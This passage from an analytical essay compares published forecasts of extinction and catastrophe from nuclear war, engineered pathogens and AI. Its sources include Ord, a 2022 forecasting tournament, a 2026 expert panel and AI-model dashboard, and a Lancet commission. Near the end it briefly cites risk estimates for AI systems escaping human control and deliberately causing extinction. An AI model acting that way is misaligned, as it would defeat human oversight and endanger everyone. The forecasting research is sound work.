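| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Tournament domain experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |

The domain experts' order matches both earlier sets, and only the superforecasters' order differs. Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the ratio of nuclear to non-anthropogenic risk. Hadshar writes that they also agree on how AI risk compares with these two, but Ord rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters rated it only five times as dangerous.

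### Why the superforecasters put nuclear war second

The superforecasters' estimates of nuclear risk were not unusually high. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord explained his 0.1% estimate as a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war multiplied by a 2% chance that it would end humanity's potential. The superforecasters' medians imply nearly the same calculation, with a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe and about a 2% chance that it would lead to extinction.

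Ord's reasons were similar too. He had expected to give a higher figure, but found that the scientists now working on nuclear winter didn't claim it could kill everyone. He also couldn't see why civilisation would collapse in New Zealand. Most of his remaining worry was about effects nobody has thought of, since nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter.

The disagreement is about engineered pathogens, for which Ord's figure is 330 times the superforecasters'. Ord's broader definition, which includes the collapse of civilisation, can't easily explain the gap. A nuclear war could also cause a collapse while leaving millions of survivors, so the broader definition should raise the nuclear figure too. Ord's period is only about a quarter longer than the tournament's, and the extra years apply to both hazards.

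A better explanation is how each side used the historical record. Ord put the risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000, partly because humans have survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries. He thought this record was a poor guide to engineered pandemics, because someone might design a pathogen to kill everyone. In the interview he attributed more of the risk to small groups with that aim than to states. Few people want to kill everyone, but as the technology gets easier to use, the number who could try may grow by a factor of thousands or millions.

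The tournament's forecasters usually started from base rates, which tends to put nuclear war first because there is almost no record of deliberate pandemics. This method probably also influenced the superforecasters' private answers about extinction.

Secrecy may also have contributed. Ord said he had held back "quite a lot" about the worst biological possibilities, and the tournament kept extinction by pathogens out of its team discussions for the same reason. The superforecasters may therefore never have seen the strongest case for ranking pathogens higher. Readers can't fully check that case either, and Ord accepts that outsiders shouldn't simply trust people who say they know of frightening possibilities.

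Other estimates of the biological risk vary. A comparison by Williams includes a 2021 Metaculus forecast of a 0.17% chance that a biological disaster would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100. It also includes a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong that gave a 0.01% chance of an "infinite impact" by 2115. That is almost the same as the superforecasters' figure, although the outcomes differ.

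The agreement among the groups that put pathogens second is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three sets of estimates come largely from people with a prior interest in existential risk. The 2008 respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophic risk, and Ord adapted his definition of existential risk from Bostrom's. In a reply under Williams's post, the team said it expected the tournament's biorisk experts to be more worried than people at the Global Health Security Conference because of how it had recruited them.

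In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire within two years, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. But a higher chance of war could not by itself move nuclear risk above engineered pathogens in Ord's ranking. Even if full-scale war were certain, a 2% chance that it ended humanity's potential would make the total risk 2%, below the 3.3% for engineered pathogens. Nuclear war would also have to become deadlier, which Ord thought possible because he expected arsenals to grow.

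### The institute's newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since run two projects that use the tournament's definition of catastrophe. Neither gives a comparable figure for nuclear war or pathogens.

The first project is the ninth survey, or wave, of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for AI and for all causes combined. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the second project, a dashboard of weekly forecasts by leading AI models. At its launch in September, the dashboard took the median forecast of two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models.

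| Catastrophe forecast | AI by 2030 | Any cause by 2030 | AI by 2050 | Any cause by 2050 | AI by 2100 | Any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | – | 2% | 4.2% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 6% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 19% |

The dashboard tracks biological risk, but its questions are about human-caused epidemics at much lower levels of harm, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. It has no separate category for nuclear war.

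These figures still give some indirect evidence about the order. If AI accounts for more than half of the total risk and the hazards don't overlap, no other single hazard can exceed it. The institute calculated each panel member's ratio of AI risk to total risk by 2100. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total to AI if AI progressed rapidly by 2030, but only about 30% if progress was slow. Most of the experts therefore seem to rank AI first for catastrophe in the rapid scenario. In the slow scenario, the other 70% could include a larger share for nuclear war, which the superforecasters ranked first for catastrophe in 2022.

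In the AI models' forecasts, AI makes up 43% of the total risk by 2030 and 71% by 2050. AI is therefore the largest danger by 2050, but another hazard could be larger by 2030, as nuclear weapons were in the forecasts of the tournament's domain experts.

The assumption that hazards don't overlap is weak. Some panel members argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a disaster without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two people could agree on how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is but attribute it to different hazards.

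Neither project is a neutral test of how AI compares with other dangers. The panel was set up to forecast AI and has no separate groups of nuclear or biological specialists. The AI models search the web before answering, so they may have found the institute's earlier results. Their forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2050 also varied widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### The Lancet commission

The most prominent recent ranking comes from a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* to study threats to health this century. The commission presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that it named 17 threats and judged that two could cause human extinction by 2100. These were nuclear war leading to global famine, and malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons.

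The commission had no historical record from which to model extinction, so it relied on expert opinion and superforecasters. According to Anderson, its figures came from the 2022 tournament. Its odds of extinction from AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, are the tournament's medians, the first rounded. The commission therefore did not independently estimate the probability of extinction from AI, although headlines such as Euronews' *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026) could give the impression that a new group of scientists had reached the same conclusion.

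Unlike the tournament, the commission based its overall list on the largest causes of future health loss that policy could reduce, according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. It measured this loss in disability-adjusted life-years, which count healthy years lost to illness, disability and early death. For each threat, it calculated the difference between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100. That difference exceeds a billion such years for each of the 17 threats.

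On this measure, obesity could rank above AI even though nobody expects it to cause extinction. As a rough calculation, if AI caused extinction in 2060, eight billion people would each lose 40 years by 2100, or 320 billion years in all. A 3% chance of that is an expected loss of about 10 billion years, while the commission's figure for obesity is 23 billion. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the commission compares best and worst futures instead of multiplying by a probability.

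The commission's extinction tier also depended on judgement about what to include. Natalia Kanem, one of its two chairs, described the risk from the top two threats as "non-zero". The risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes is also non-zero, but the commission left them out as too unlikely to matter before 2100. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, CSIS's summary of a podcast with the other chair, reports that the commission thought it too early to include mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

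The commission places pandemics among the other 15 threats, below the extinction tier. But it counts biological weapons made with AI under malicious use of AI, so its tiers don't show whether it considers engineered pathogens less dangerous than nuclear war. This weakens the support the tiers give to the superforecasters, who also had AI and nuclear war in the first two places.

The focus on malicious use is another mismatch, because the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI in general, including AI systems that escape human control. In the institute's 2023 study of AI risk, the concerned group put extinction caused deliberately by an AI system at 12% and extinction through human misuse at 0.5%. If the tournament's AI experts had divided their 3% estimate in the same proportions, misuse would account for about 0.12%, well below the nuclear experts' 0.55%.

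The sceptics in that study gave 0.02% for deliberate extinction by AI and 0.03% for misuse. Splitting the superforecasters' 0.38% in the same proportions gives about 0.23% for misuse, still above their nuclear figure of 0.074%. These calculations are only illustrative, but they show that malicious use of AI could rank above or below nuclear war, depending on whose views one uses.

### Which figures can go side by side

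The 2008 survey is the closest match to the tournament's extinction questions, with the same end date and nearly the same outcome. Ord's figures are useful for comparing the order of the hazards, but he defines the outcome more broadly, so they are a poor guide to whether the tournament's probabilities are too low.

The panel and the dashboard use the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, so it is reasonable to compare their AI forecasts with the tournament's. The forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 5% from the panel's experts, 12.3% from the AI models, 12% from the tournament's AI experts and 2.13% from its superforecasters. The wording about AI's role varies slightly, and the dashboard's requirement that AI be the "proximate cause" might exclude a nuclear war that AI only helped to start.

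Forecasts of smaller disasters don't belong in the same ranking. Forecasters in the institute's 2024 nuclear survey estimated the risk of 10 million deaths, and those in the 2025 biological study by Williams and colleagues estimated the risk of 100,000 deaths. In the panel's ninth survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

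Even careful sources sometimes confuse extinction with other bad outcomes. In its post launching the dashboard, the Forecasting Research Institute writes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%. Anderson reports the estimate as a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI, which could include many outcomes that people would survive.
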